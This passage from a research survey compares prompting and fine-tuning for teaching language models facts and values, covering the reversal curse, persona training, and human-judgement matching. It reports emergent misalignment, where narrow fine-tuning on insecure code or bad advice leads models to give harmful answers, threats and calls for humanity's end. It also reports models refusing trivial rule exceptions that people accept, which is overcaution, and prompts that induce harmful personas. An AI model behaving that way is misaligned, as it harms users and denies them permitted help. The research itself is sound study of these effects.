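The clearest evidence that a model can carry over too little comes from invented facts, because the model can't have seen them in pre-training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave several sets of such facts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, either by pasting a set into the prompt or by fine-tuning on it. They then tested the model on conclusions that follow from the facts but aren't stated in the set.

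One dataset, taken from earlier research, has 3,600 examples about fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film. In the test, the model sees the description and chooses among four names. It was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt, but after fine-tuning its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% it would get by guessing.

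Researchers call this failure the reversal curse: a model trained on "A is B" can't get from B to A. The SFT loss helps explain it. Training on the sentence about Barrington raises $p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})$, and no term of the loss contains $p(\text{name} \mid \text{description})$. Bayes' rule links the two,

$$p(\text{name} \mid \text{description}) = \frac{p(\text{description} \mid \text{name})\, p(\text{name})}{p(\text{description})},$$

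but nothing in training makes the model's probabilities obey it. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can look it up from either end.

The score of nearly zero overstates the problem because the training data also included celebrities whose names did follow their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always chose one of those names, whatever the description. With different wrong options, it might have scored at chance.

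Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested the explanation by changing what the model has to predict. During training, they hid parts of each sentence, sometimes including the name, and had the model fill them in. Gemma 3 4B then answered 45% of the reversed celebrity questions correctly, and the older BERT answered 86%. When the researchers never hid the celebrities' names, accuracy fell to zero, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions.

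In the models' internal activations, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. This suggests the repaired models store the two directions as separate entries instead of one fact they can use either way. The classifier could only detect linear relations, so a nonlinear link may exist.

### Where the gap narrows

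Prompting had a smaller advantage in most of Lampinen and colleagues' other tests, which used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew.

| What the model had to infer | Facts in the prompt | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's name from the description | Nearly always right | Near zero |
| The reverse of comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Better than fine-tuning, by a smaller margin | Weaker |
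| The conclusion of a two-step syllogism | Much better than fine-tuning | Somewhat above chance |
| Reversals and syllogisms within a large body of related facts | Moderately better than fine-tuning | Above chance on reversals |
| Facts about a category that training mentions only once | Barely better than fine-tuning | Poor |

The large body of related facts consisted of 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relationships between categories matched the real world, but the words were invented: dogs were "gruds", mammals were "abmes" and warm-blooded was "rony". The model had to infer that gruds are rony from the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Fine-tuning did better at reversals here than with the celebrities, probably because other facts supported the same conclusion. If the articles state both that birds include eagles and that eagles have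 wings, the wings are additional evidence that eagles are birds.

In the last row of the table, the model received only the larger category that something belonged to and had to infer everything else about it. Neither method did well. This condition probably most resembles a small dataset of values, where many kinds of situation appear once or not at all.

Prompting also has weaknesses that the celebrity result doesn't show. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the facts in the prompt dropped considerably. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. And with Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, plain fine-tuning beat prompting on some tests, including syllogisms.

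They also tried a procedure instead of facts. It was an invented operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. With few examples, prompting usually did better than fine-tuning. More examples improved fine-tuning but made little difference to prompting, much as in the instruction-following experiments with Mistral and Llama.

### Writing out the inferences before training

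If a model doesn't learn what its training data implies through fine-tuning, developers can add those implications to the data beforehand. Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to generate them in two ways. First, they gave it single sentences to rephrase and reverse, so "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". Second, they gave it the whole dataset along with one target document, and it wrote down everything that followed from that document in light of the rest. They then fine-tuned on the original and added text together.

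With the added sentences, fine-tuning came close to the accuracy of prompting on the celebrity test. It did better than prompting on the simple reversals and syllogisms, and on many of the tests with related facts. They also helped the smaller Gemini model. The added sentences turn conclusions into training targets, which the reversal test had lacked, without adding new information.

Training also worked better when the researchers split the expanded documents into single sentences. In a long document, an earlier sentence may already reveal a fact, so the model assigns a high probability to a later sentence that restates it and learns little from it.

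A developer with eight conversations about tradition could do something similar. They could put the conversations in a prompt, ask a model what the same attitude would mean for a funeral, a school holiday or an old market, then check the answers and train on them. This is close to training a model on its own prompted outputs, but the purpose is to cover situations the examples leave out.

The method is riskier with values than with facts. A model can use logic to work out whether zax are shorter than trillips, but it has to guess from eight conversations what respect for tradition requires of a town council. If the guess is wrong, training will reinforce it. Adding more text from a capable model can also make results worse. Jiang and colleagues got worse results on helpfulness and harmlessness when they expanded their data this way, though they mostly rephrased existing answers instead of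 adding inferences.

### When both methods use the same model

The idea that prompting generalises better is older than these experiments, and some of the early evidence for it came from unfair comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that most studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa-large with 350 million. The studies also often used different numbers of examples for the two methods.

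They repeated the comparison with seven sizes of OPT, an open model family, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Both methods used 16 examples of a task in which the model classifies whether one sentence implies another. The out-of-distribution test, HANS, detects models that predict implication whenever two sentences share the same words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but such a model would predict that it does.

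With examples from the RTE dataset, fine-tuning beat prompting on HANS by 11 percentage points when both used the 13-billion-parameter model, but trailed by 2 points when both used the 30-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning had looked bad because of comparisons between models of different sizes. For example, prompting the 30-billion-parameter model beats fine-tuning the 125-million-parameter one by 11 points.

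Mosbach and colleagues conclude that prompting and fine-tuning generalise about equally well, with fine-tuning often ahead. Neither was reliable. Results varied widely with the random choice of 16 examples, and on another task, recognising paraphrases, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer. Encouragingly for people with little data, 50 out-of-distribution examples were enough to tell which saved copies of a model would generalise well.

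Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, went further in removing outside influences. They invented languages, each with its own grammar, made up of meaningless strings of symbols, and used the same strings for fine-tuning and prompting. They then tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a correct string than to a copy with one error. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1.

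On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning usually scored higher than prompting. All 18 base models the researchers tested, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average score for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. But when the researchers changed one to five rules of the grammar, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only when a single rule had changed.

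Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two weakest models at learning these languages from a prompt. Yet with up to 30 ordinary questions and answers, prompting this model had worked better than fine-tuning it. A likely reason is that the model had already learned the style of helpful answers in pre-training, so the examples only had to bring it out, but it had not learned the patterns in the strings of arbitrary symbols. If so, a prompt should generalise best for values that are common in the pre-training data.

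The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they test different things. Lampinen and colleagues test whether a model can reverse or combine particular facts, which it can reread if they are in the prompt. The other two studies test whether a model can learn a rule from examples. Prompting is clearly better for reversing or combining facts, at least in a capable model, but the better method for learning rules depends on the model and the task.

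### From facts to values

Results about facts only partly apply to values. The invented facts were new to the model, but respect for tradition isn't, since any large model's training data includes a great deal about it. Training on a value therefore mostly changes when the model applies what it has already learned and how much weight it gives that knowledge. "Attend the memorial dinner" also has no obvious reverse.

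The factual tests are most relevant when a value depends on specific knowledge. Suppose a community expects mourners to stay away from weddings for a year, and a training example advises a widow to do so. If a bride later asks which relatives may be unable to come, a fine-tuned model may fail to mention those in mourning, while a model with the example in its prompt probably will mention them.

These tests can't show whether a model will give tradition appropriate weight in a new dilemma. The eight conversations don't logically imply a correct answer about the market, and people who value tradition may disagree about it. Tests on values themselves had mixed results for both methods. The effects of training carried over for several of Schwartz's values but not for conformity, and prompts sometimes made results worse on unfamiliar questions and follow-ups.

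In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) study how deeply a model takes on another person's outlook, which is closer to values. They had Llama 3.3 70B adopt 15 historical characters, including Darwin, using a prompt, biographical facts in the prompt, or LoRA fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They also used open character training, which applies preference tuning toward a written description of the character and then trains the model on self-descriptions.

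After SFT on the 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. Its answers to broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, scored 87 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59 for the prompt alone. But the training had only a limited effect on the model's reasoning. The researchers gave it a false claim from the character's era, such as that a luminiferous ether transmits light, and asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The model reasoned from the claim only 35% of the time after SFT, compared with 70% after open character training.

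A check of the model's activations gave a similar result. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones, and set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. SFT raised the scores of the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, and open character training raised them by 0.12.

Three hundred examples can thus teach a model to imitate a voice convincingly without much of the thinking behind it, which fits the evidence that small datasets mostly teach style. However, the study measures factual beliefs, and a model can adopt a value, such as putting family duty before a concert, without adopting a factual belief, such as the existence of the ether.

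### Training that spreads too far

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior far more than intended. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that would injure users and calls for the end of humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sports advice.

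In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, the model wrote "end the friendship", but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun.

Not every harmful answer after fine-tuning counts. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, require that fine-tuning caused the change, that both the question and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, and that the model hasn't simply become less capable. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterward, its shift is

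$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore gives a shift of 0.5, half of the possible increase.

The average shift ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's bad answers may be mistakes, because it also lost almost 7 percentage points on capability tests. Qwen3.8's shift may be so small partly because LoRA could change the attention components in only a quarter of its layers. As a control, the researchers trained on the same questions with good answers. The shift was then close to zero, which shows that the bad answers caused the problem, not fine-tuning itself.

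Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its shift, but Schreiber and Goldstein did. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only the two largest kinds of instruct model, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The two findings can be reconciled, because Domingues and colleagues' models had at most 70 billion parameters and, after training on insecure code, gave on average no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use. Their large shifts came mostly from other datasets.

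### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. After 8 of 40 updates, or about 1,000 examples, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 93% of the skill in one run and all of it in the other, with no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping was less effective with medical data, where it avoided misalignment in 67% of cases.

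Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, seem to disagree. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell. They tried several learning rate schedules, hoping to find a model that had learned the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. On their set of 320 harmfulness questions, no run was more than about 2 points safer, on a 100-point scale, than a run with a higher loss.

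Both results can be true because the training loss can keep falling after the model has learned the skill. Training past that point adds little skill but, on this evidence, much of the misalignment, so stopping early may be worthwhile even when a small dataset shows no sign of ordinary overfitting.

Good data doesn't remove the risk entirely. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The answers with the most downvotes produced more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones produced some.

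### What decides how far training spreads

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effects of training spread to whatever the model already represents as similar to the training examples. Their explanation is plainer than the popular one, that bad examples strengthen an evil character the model learned from its pre-training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. Prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers after training. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

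They then changed the form of the training data but not its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the advice, and insecure code as answers to people asking for programming tips. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. So similarity depends on a question's format as well as its subject.

Zhang and colleagues' measurements support this. Fine-tuning moved the activations for training prompts and test prompts in similar directions, and the more two prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly their activations moved. The approximation for spillover predicts the same pattern for single training steps.

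The same logic should apply to good examples, and someone with a small dataset can take advantage of it. If users will ask for advice in ordinary conversation, the training examples should be ordinary conversations rather than survey items or essays about tradition.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that the system prompt used during training also affects how far a behaviour carries over to other prompts. They fine-tuned two small models toward four behaviours, including the harmless habit of mentioning goblins. Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. They defined the narrowness of a behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under the others. A habit that appears in 90% of answers under the training prompt and an average of 30% under the others has a narrowness of 60 points.

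A habit of mentioning goblins, trained under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", spread to nearly every other context. The habit was more likely to stay confined to its training prompt when the model represented that prompt as further from its default character. Across all behaviours, this distance, measured before training, correlated with narrowness (how confined a behaviour stayed) at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reducing the distance also reduced narrowness. When the researchers first trained a playful character to answer generic text as the default assistant would, the narrowness of sycophancy trained under that character fell from 26.0 points to 5.6.

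An operator who wants the model to respect tradition everywhere should therefore train it under the plain prompt that users will get. An operator who wants this only in one setting, such as a family-advice service, could train under a distinctive system prompt, though some of the behaviour may still appear elsewhere. Zhao, Wu and colleagues reduce this spread by penalizing changes from the model's earlier behaviour.

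Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil character, while Zhao, Wu and colleagues explain their results through a default one. But both find that the effects of training spread most to contexts that the model represents as close to the training context, and this is the finding a developer can act on. Why the effects of narrow training spread at all is still an open question, as Domingues and colleagues say.

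### Broad shifts from a prompt

Examples in a prompt can have a broad effect too. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in a model's prompt without naming him. One example answer says the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. With about six such facts, Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that identified it as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions, about topics such as gender roles and ruling the world, fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a wider set of 38 questions, it fell less, from 91 to 74.

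The effect depended heavily on the facts and the model.

| Material in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Facts about Hitler | Llama identified as him almost always by 15 facts; GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% and stayed better aligned |
| The film character Terminator, in the year when he is a killer | About 30% evil answers from Llama after 32 examples; 70–79% from GPT-4.1 |
| US presidents | 40–60% of answers in keeping with the president's era after 32 examples |
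| German cities, Israeli dishes, names of birds | Essentially no shift, even with 90 examples |

The three datasets that failed came from research on broad shifts after fine-tuning. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt needs to point to a coherent character the model has already learned well, and lists of cities or dishes don't. This is plausible, but they tried only a few datasets, and a list may also fail because little in it bears on how to answer other questions.

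A prompted shift is probably shallower than a trained one. Replying to a reader who had tried to repeat the experiment, Berczi and colleagues said that the models often recognise what the user wants and infer which character to play, so the effect is largely role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts hardly changed which claims the model represented internally as true, whereas training on bad medical advice raised false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 on that measure.

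Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of shift directly. On a 100-point scale for harmfulness, four models averaged 28 after training on insecure code, 50 when instructed in a system prompt to be evil, and 17 when given eight harmful demonstrations. Only the trained models became consistently less harmful with distance from the training data. The researchers take this as evidence that training and prompting work differently. But the comparison isn't quite fair for the demonstrations, because they were answers to general questions and the researchers measured distance from the insecure code. Harmfulness might well have declined with distance from the demonstrations themselves.

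Examples chosen to convey a value can also suggest a particular kind of person. Eight conversations that respect tradition could also fit a speaker with strict views on gender roles, and a model that infers such a speaker may bring those views into its answers. Examples from people who share the value but differ in other ways should make that inference less likely, both in a prompt and in training data.

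## When has fine-tuning on little data matched people's judgements better than prompting?

Fine-tuning looks better than prompting in several studies where the model had to match decisions people had made, such as whether to bend a rule or which patient should get a kidney. These studies show that training on a small dataset can work where particular prompts failed. But none of them gave both methods the same examples, and a better prompt might have worked too. When Jiang and colleagues instead scored written answers for a set of values, prompting did at least as well as fine-tuning.

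### Bending a rule by one cent

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) studied when people and models make exceptions to a rule. In one of their ten scenarios, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and asks you not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more. Its price varies across six versions, from $25 down to $10.01. Other scenarios involve a customer returning a shirt that arrived torn, or a driver who could run a red light to help someone who has fainted.

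The researchers asked 303 people in the United States to decide what to do in all ten scenarios and explain their decisions. Each person saw one random version of each scenario, so every version got about 50 answers. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people said they would buy it. The 13 models in the study mostly refused to make even small exceptions.

To measure the gap, the researchers compared the model's refusal rate $r_{ij}$ with people's refusal rate $h_{ij}$ for each version $j$ of each scenario $i$, and averaged the absolute differences:

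$$D = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{6} |r_{ij} - h_{ij}|.$$

A model that never buys the $10.01 flour is off by 92.3 percentage points on that version.

Two kinds of prompt did little to close the gap. One told the model to decide using a particular ethical framework, such as consequentialism or virtue ethics, but GPT-4o mostly used the framework to justify the same refusal. For example, its consequentialist justification was that overspending by a cent could upset the friend. The other prompt told the model to reason step by step before deciding, which reduced GPT-4o-mini's average gap from 45.3 to 40.6 points.

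Fine-tuning reduced the gap much further. The researchers trained a separate model on each scenario, using people's yes-or-no answers either alone or with their explanations. The table shows the average gap in percentage points.

| Model | Before tuning | Tuned on yes or no | Tuned on explained answers | Explained answers, tested on other scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
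| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Each training set had 303 answers, except that GPT-4o's sets of answers with explanations had only 50. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies, so the fine-tuned GPT-4o models cover only four or five of the ten scenarios.

The drop from 42.6 to 15.9 points is large for 50 examples, but it overstates what GPT-4o learned. The researchers tested the model on the scenario it was trained on, and the people they compared it with included those who wrote its training answers. Gemini was trained on all the answers used to calculate the human refusal rates, so its scores in the two middle columns mainly show that it can reproduce its training data.

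The last column is better evidence because it shows how the models did on new scenarios. A model trained only on the flour scenario had to decide about late essays and pizza deliveries, and GPT-4o's gap from people's judgements was still little more than half of what it had been before tuning. Gemini did better on new scenarios than on those it had trained on. This could have happened if the researchers averaged the refusal rates of their ten Gemini models before comparing them with people's, because errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

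Temperature may also account for some of the improvement. The untuned models ran at a temperature of 0, so their answers hardly varied, while the tuned ones ran at the default temperature. If people split evenly on a question, a model that always gives the same answer is off by 50 points, and a model that varies its answers comes closer without judging any better. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues checked some of the tuned models at a temperature of 0 and found them still much more lenient than the untuned ones, so temperature can't explain the whole effect.

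A more serious limitation is that nobody put the 50 explained answers in a prompt, so only the training data contained information about how people decide. A prompt with a few dozen of the same answers, or even one sentence saying that most people overlook trivial breaches, might have worked well too.

### More than leniency

A model can get closer to people's refusal rates by refusing less often, even if it doesn't distinguish a one-cent breach from a $15 one. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the versions.

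Suppose people refuse a large, a medium and a small breach 90%, 60% and 10% of the time. A model that refuses every breach 50% of the time is off by 30 percentage points on average, and shuffling its three identical rates doesn't change that. A model that refuses them 70%, 50% and 30% of the time is off by only 17 points on average, but by 43 if its rates are reversed. So the correct order gives the smallest gap only if the model responds to the size of the breach.

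Six versions can be put in 720 orders. For both the tuned GPT-4o and Gemini models, the correct order gave a smaller gap than the shuffled orders, so the models had learned more than leniency. The test doesn't measure how much more they learned, and an untuned model that responded slightly to the size of a breach might also pass it. After GPT-4o was tuned on explanations, its refusal rates still differed significantly from people's on 18 of 30 versions.

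### Do explanations help?

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues emphasise that it was critical to train on how people decide, not just what they decide. Their GPT-4o results support this, since 50 answers with explanations worked far better than 303 without. But with Gemini, answers without explanations worked slightly better than the same number with them.

GPT-4o's result may be partly due to the length of the explained answers, which average just over 18 words. Fifty of them contain about 900 words, three times as many as 303 one-word answers, so the explained dataset was arguably larger. Gemini was also more flexible to begin with and may have had less room to improve.

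Each training answer starts with "Yes" or "No" and gives the reason afterwards, so the tuned model has already given its answer by the time it writes "It's only a penny more". The explanations therefore can't have helped by making the model reason before answering. If they improved its decisions, they must have done so during training, by changing weights that the model also uses to choose its first word.

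### Choosing who gets a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used a larger dataset with a narrower question. In an earlier study, 132 people each decided 40 cases in which two patients need the only available kidney. The cases give each patient's age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependent children. The paper fine-tuned four open models with LoRA for one epoch on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. In a second version of the dataset, people could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows how often each model predicted the person's decision.

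| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

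All four models improved by 13 to 21 points. In the audit of how models divide treasure, Phi-4 had gained much of its accuracy by always answering yes. Giving the same answer every time wouldn't work here, because the patients' details were random and a model that always chose Patient A should be right only about half the time. The tuned models' preferences also moved toward those in the training data. For instance, they chose the lighter drinker more often than before, as people do.

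The last two rows show that a decision tree limited to four successive questions did as well as the best language model when there were two options. With so few attributes per patient and a fixed set of answers, a developer who only wants to predict the decision doesn't need a language model.

Dickerson and colleagues also tried prompting, though on a different task. They gave eight models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict that person's other 20. When each decision had two options, the models averaged 58.6% accuracy without the examples and 58.4% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 58.5% to 64.2%, but DeepSeek-V3 fell from 59.9% to 54.4%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions scored 82.4%.

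That is the clearest evidence in these studies that prompted models can make poor use of good examples. The 20 decisions contained enough information to predict the person's choices fairly well, but the prompted models hardly used it. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning a language model on 20 decisions would have worked better. Their tuned models had almost 200 times as many examples and predicted the choices of a whole group.

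### Learning to hesitate

When people couldn't decide which of two patients should get a kidney, they sometimes chose to flip a coin, and they did so at similar rates across most cases. Untuned models seldom chose the coin flip. Dickerson and colleagues reworded the option in several ways, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". The rewording affected a few models, but all of them still chose the option far less often than people did.

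Fine-tuning made the models flip a coin more often. They did so in a substantial share of cases, but often not in the cases where people did. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

Differences between people may explain much of this. The tuned models' input didn't identify who was deciding, and one person may flip a coin in a case that another finds easy. Dickerson and colleagues fitted a small neural network to each person separately. In the version with coin flips, these networks predicted 76.1% of decisions correctly, compared with 66.6% for a network fitted to everyone. The test sets differed somewhat, but the gap suggests that no model could do very well without information about who was deciding.

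Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the whole distribution of people's choices instead of single answers. They also warn that their cases leave out medical compatibility, logistics and law, and that most participants came from Western, educated and rich populations. Matching these judgements is therefore far from enough to justify using a model to allocate kidneys.

### Ten examples against five thousand

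The comparison is harder with free-form answers, because a value can be present in them to any degree. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) used two dimensions on which people's values differ around the world. One runs from traditional values (religion, family and authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression (autonomy and diversity). The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same questions in English, almost all their answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values.

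The researchers then tried to move two Llama models toward each end of both dimensions. They started with opening questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics, and paired each one with four candidate answers. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best expressed the target value.

For prompting, they put ten random questions with the chosen answers in the system prompt and asked the model to infer the user's preferences. For SFT, they trained the model on the chosen answers to about 4,900 questions. They then trained the SFT model further with DPO, pairing each chosen answer with the three rejected ones. The judge compared each new model's answers with the original model's on 608 test questions. A score of 50% means no change from the original model.

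| Target value | Prompt, 8B | SFT, 8B | SFT and DPO, 8B | Prompt, 70B | SFT, 70B | SFT and DPO, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53.8% | 57.0% | 70.1% | 56.2% | 55.3% | 64.0% |
| Traditional | 52.5% | 69.6% | 81.2% | 58.5% | 70.8% | 81.6% |
| Self-expression | 77.0% | 77.1% | 95.8% | 86.2% | 70.3% | 87.1% |
| Survival | 42.8% | 73.9% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 78.4% | 85.2% |

SFT followed by DPO scored highest in every row for both models, although its lead over prompting for self-expression on the larger model was within the margin of error. That was also the only case where prompting clearly beat SFT alone. For survival values, the ten examples moved the smaller model in the wrong direction.

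Fine-tuning did better than prompting, especially for traditional and survival values, which models rarely express by default. But it used almost 500 times as many examples as the prompt. The prompt also didn't name the value, so the model had to infer it from ten answers to unrelated questions. An instruction to emphasise family, religion and established customs might have worked much better.

The training data behind the table's results came from a prompt. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all four candidate answers at once, after an instruction to make them "represent diverse values". When it wrote the four answers independently, they were too similar for any method to learn much, and SFT and DPO on the smaller model scored 50.9% for survival values instead of 80.8%. On a separate set of everyday questions, asking for diverse values in this way raised the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional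 answer from an average of 15% to 60%. The model could therefore already write traditional answers when asked for variety.

When a dataset is small, it matters a lot that the candidate answers differ. If relatives choose among four answers about a memorial dinner, and all four recommend doing whatever feels right, their choices can't teach a model anything about tradition.

The scores also depend on a single GPT-4o judge, which both picked the training answers and compared the final models, so training could fit that judge's biases. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge matched their labels 85.8% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values and 78.3% for the other dimension. The scores don't measure how useful the answers are, either. With its first settings, one DPO run produced counting or endless repetition, and Zhang and colleagues had to keep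 that model closer to its starting point.

### Training on survey ratings

Survey ratings are much cheaper training data than written answers. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, training on such ratings carried over to moral judgements for several values but not for conformity. The paper doesn't compare this training with prompting, but it gives some idea of when the training carries over. The researchers turned 594 short statements that express Schwartz's values into about 16,000 survey questions by varying the wording.

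Most of the training runs aimed to lower a model's ratings of one value. The training data set the ratings for that value to 1 on a scale from 1 to 6 and kept the model's own ratings for the other nine values. On new statements, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, depending on the model, while ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6.

The researchers then gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. GPT-4o had labelled each post with its main value and with the verdict that somebody who cares about this value would give. Two people checked about a tenth of the labels and found them mostly reasonable. The model had three possible verdicts, and the paper measures the shift in their probabilities as

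$$G = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta p_{\text{other}},$$

where "low" is the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value and "high" is the opposite verdict. If 10 points of probability move from "high" to "low", $G$ is 20 points.

The average shift was 5.1 points for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B. Even Qwen's average is equivalent to moving only about 9 points of probability from one verdict to the other. Results varied greatly between values. Lowering security shifted Qwen's verdicts by 60.7 points, but lowering conformity moved all three models slightly in the wrong direction. Tradition did no better than conformity, but was tested on only 31 posts.

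The wording of the statements seems to explain part of the failure with conformity. About three-quarters of the conformity statements used words of restraint, such as "follow", "obey" and "rules", and only a fifth used words of action, such as "choose" or "support". When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, the shift went from negative to positive in all three models, though it stayed below 4 points. When they rewrote the statements for three other values in the opposite way, the shift weakened in every model. This suggests that a training example about visiting the family graves every spring would teach tradition better than one about the duty to respect custom.

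Training raised a value less effectively than it lowered one. The average shift was 0.6 points for Falcon, 3.6 for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen. The models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them. This matters for alignment because developers more often want to add a value than to remove one.

The effect on behaviour also depended on how closely the survey matched the task. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that reward players for reaching goals, lowering achievement reduced all three models' scores. Lowering power had mixed effects, perhaps because the survey statements were about legitimate influence and the games also measure harmful ways of seeking power.

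### Prompts that hardly changed decisions

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024), in *DailyDilemmas*, tried to steer GPT-4-turbo's decisions with system prompts. Their dataset has 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and GPT-4 listed the values behind each action. The researchers took principles that OpenAI had published for its models and wrote two system prompts for each, one favouring values that support the principle and one favouring values that conflict with it.

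For the principle of protecting people's privacy, one prompt favoured privacy and the other favoured openness, including transparency, but both made the model choose privacy more often. For a principle against trying to change anyone's mind, both prompts strengthened the model's preference for understanding and respect. Chiu and colleagues conclude that users can't effectively steer the model's priorities this way.

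That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, which comes from one model, now very old, and one pair of short prompts per principle. The model's original choices on the privacy dilemmas included only 14 relevant value labels, so a few changed decisions could have reversed the result.

Still, the GPT-4-turbo result contrasts with Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment, in which a prompt that named tradition nearly doubled the number of replies that gained that value. One difference is that their model wrote freely, so it could add a sentence about custom without changing its advice, while GPT-4-turbo had to choose between two actions. Prompting may more easily change what an answer mentions than what it recommends, which would also explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers sometimes named Confucian values without applying them.

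A broader test comes from Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They put between one and several statements of a trait, such as the importance of being thorough, in the system prompt as principles. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their index for steering in the positive direction is

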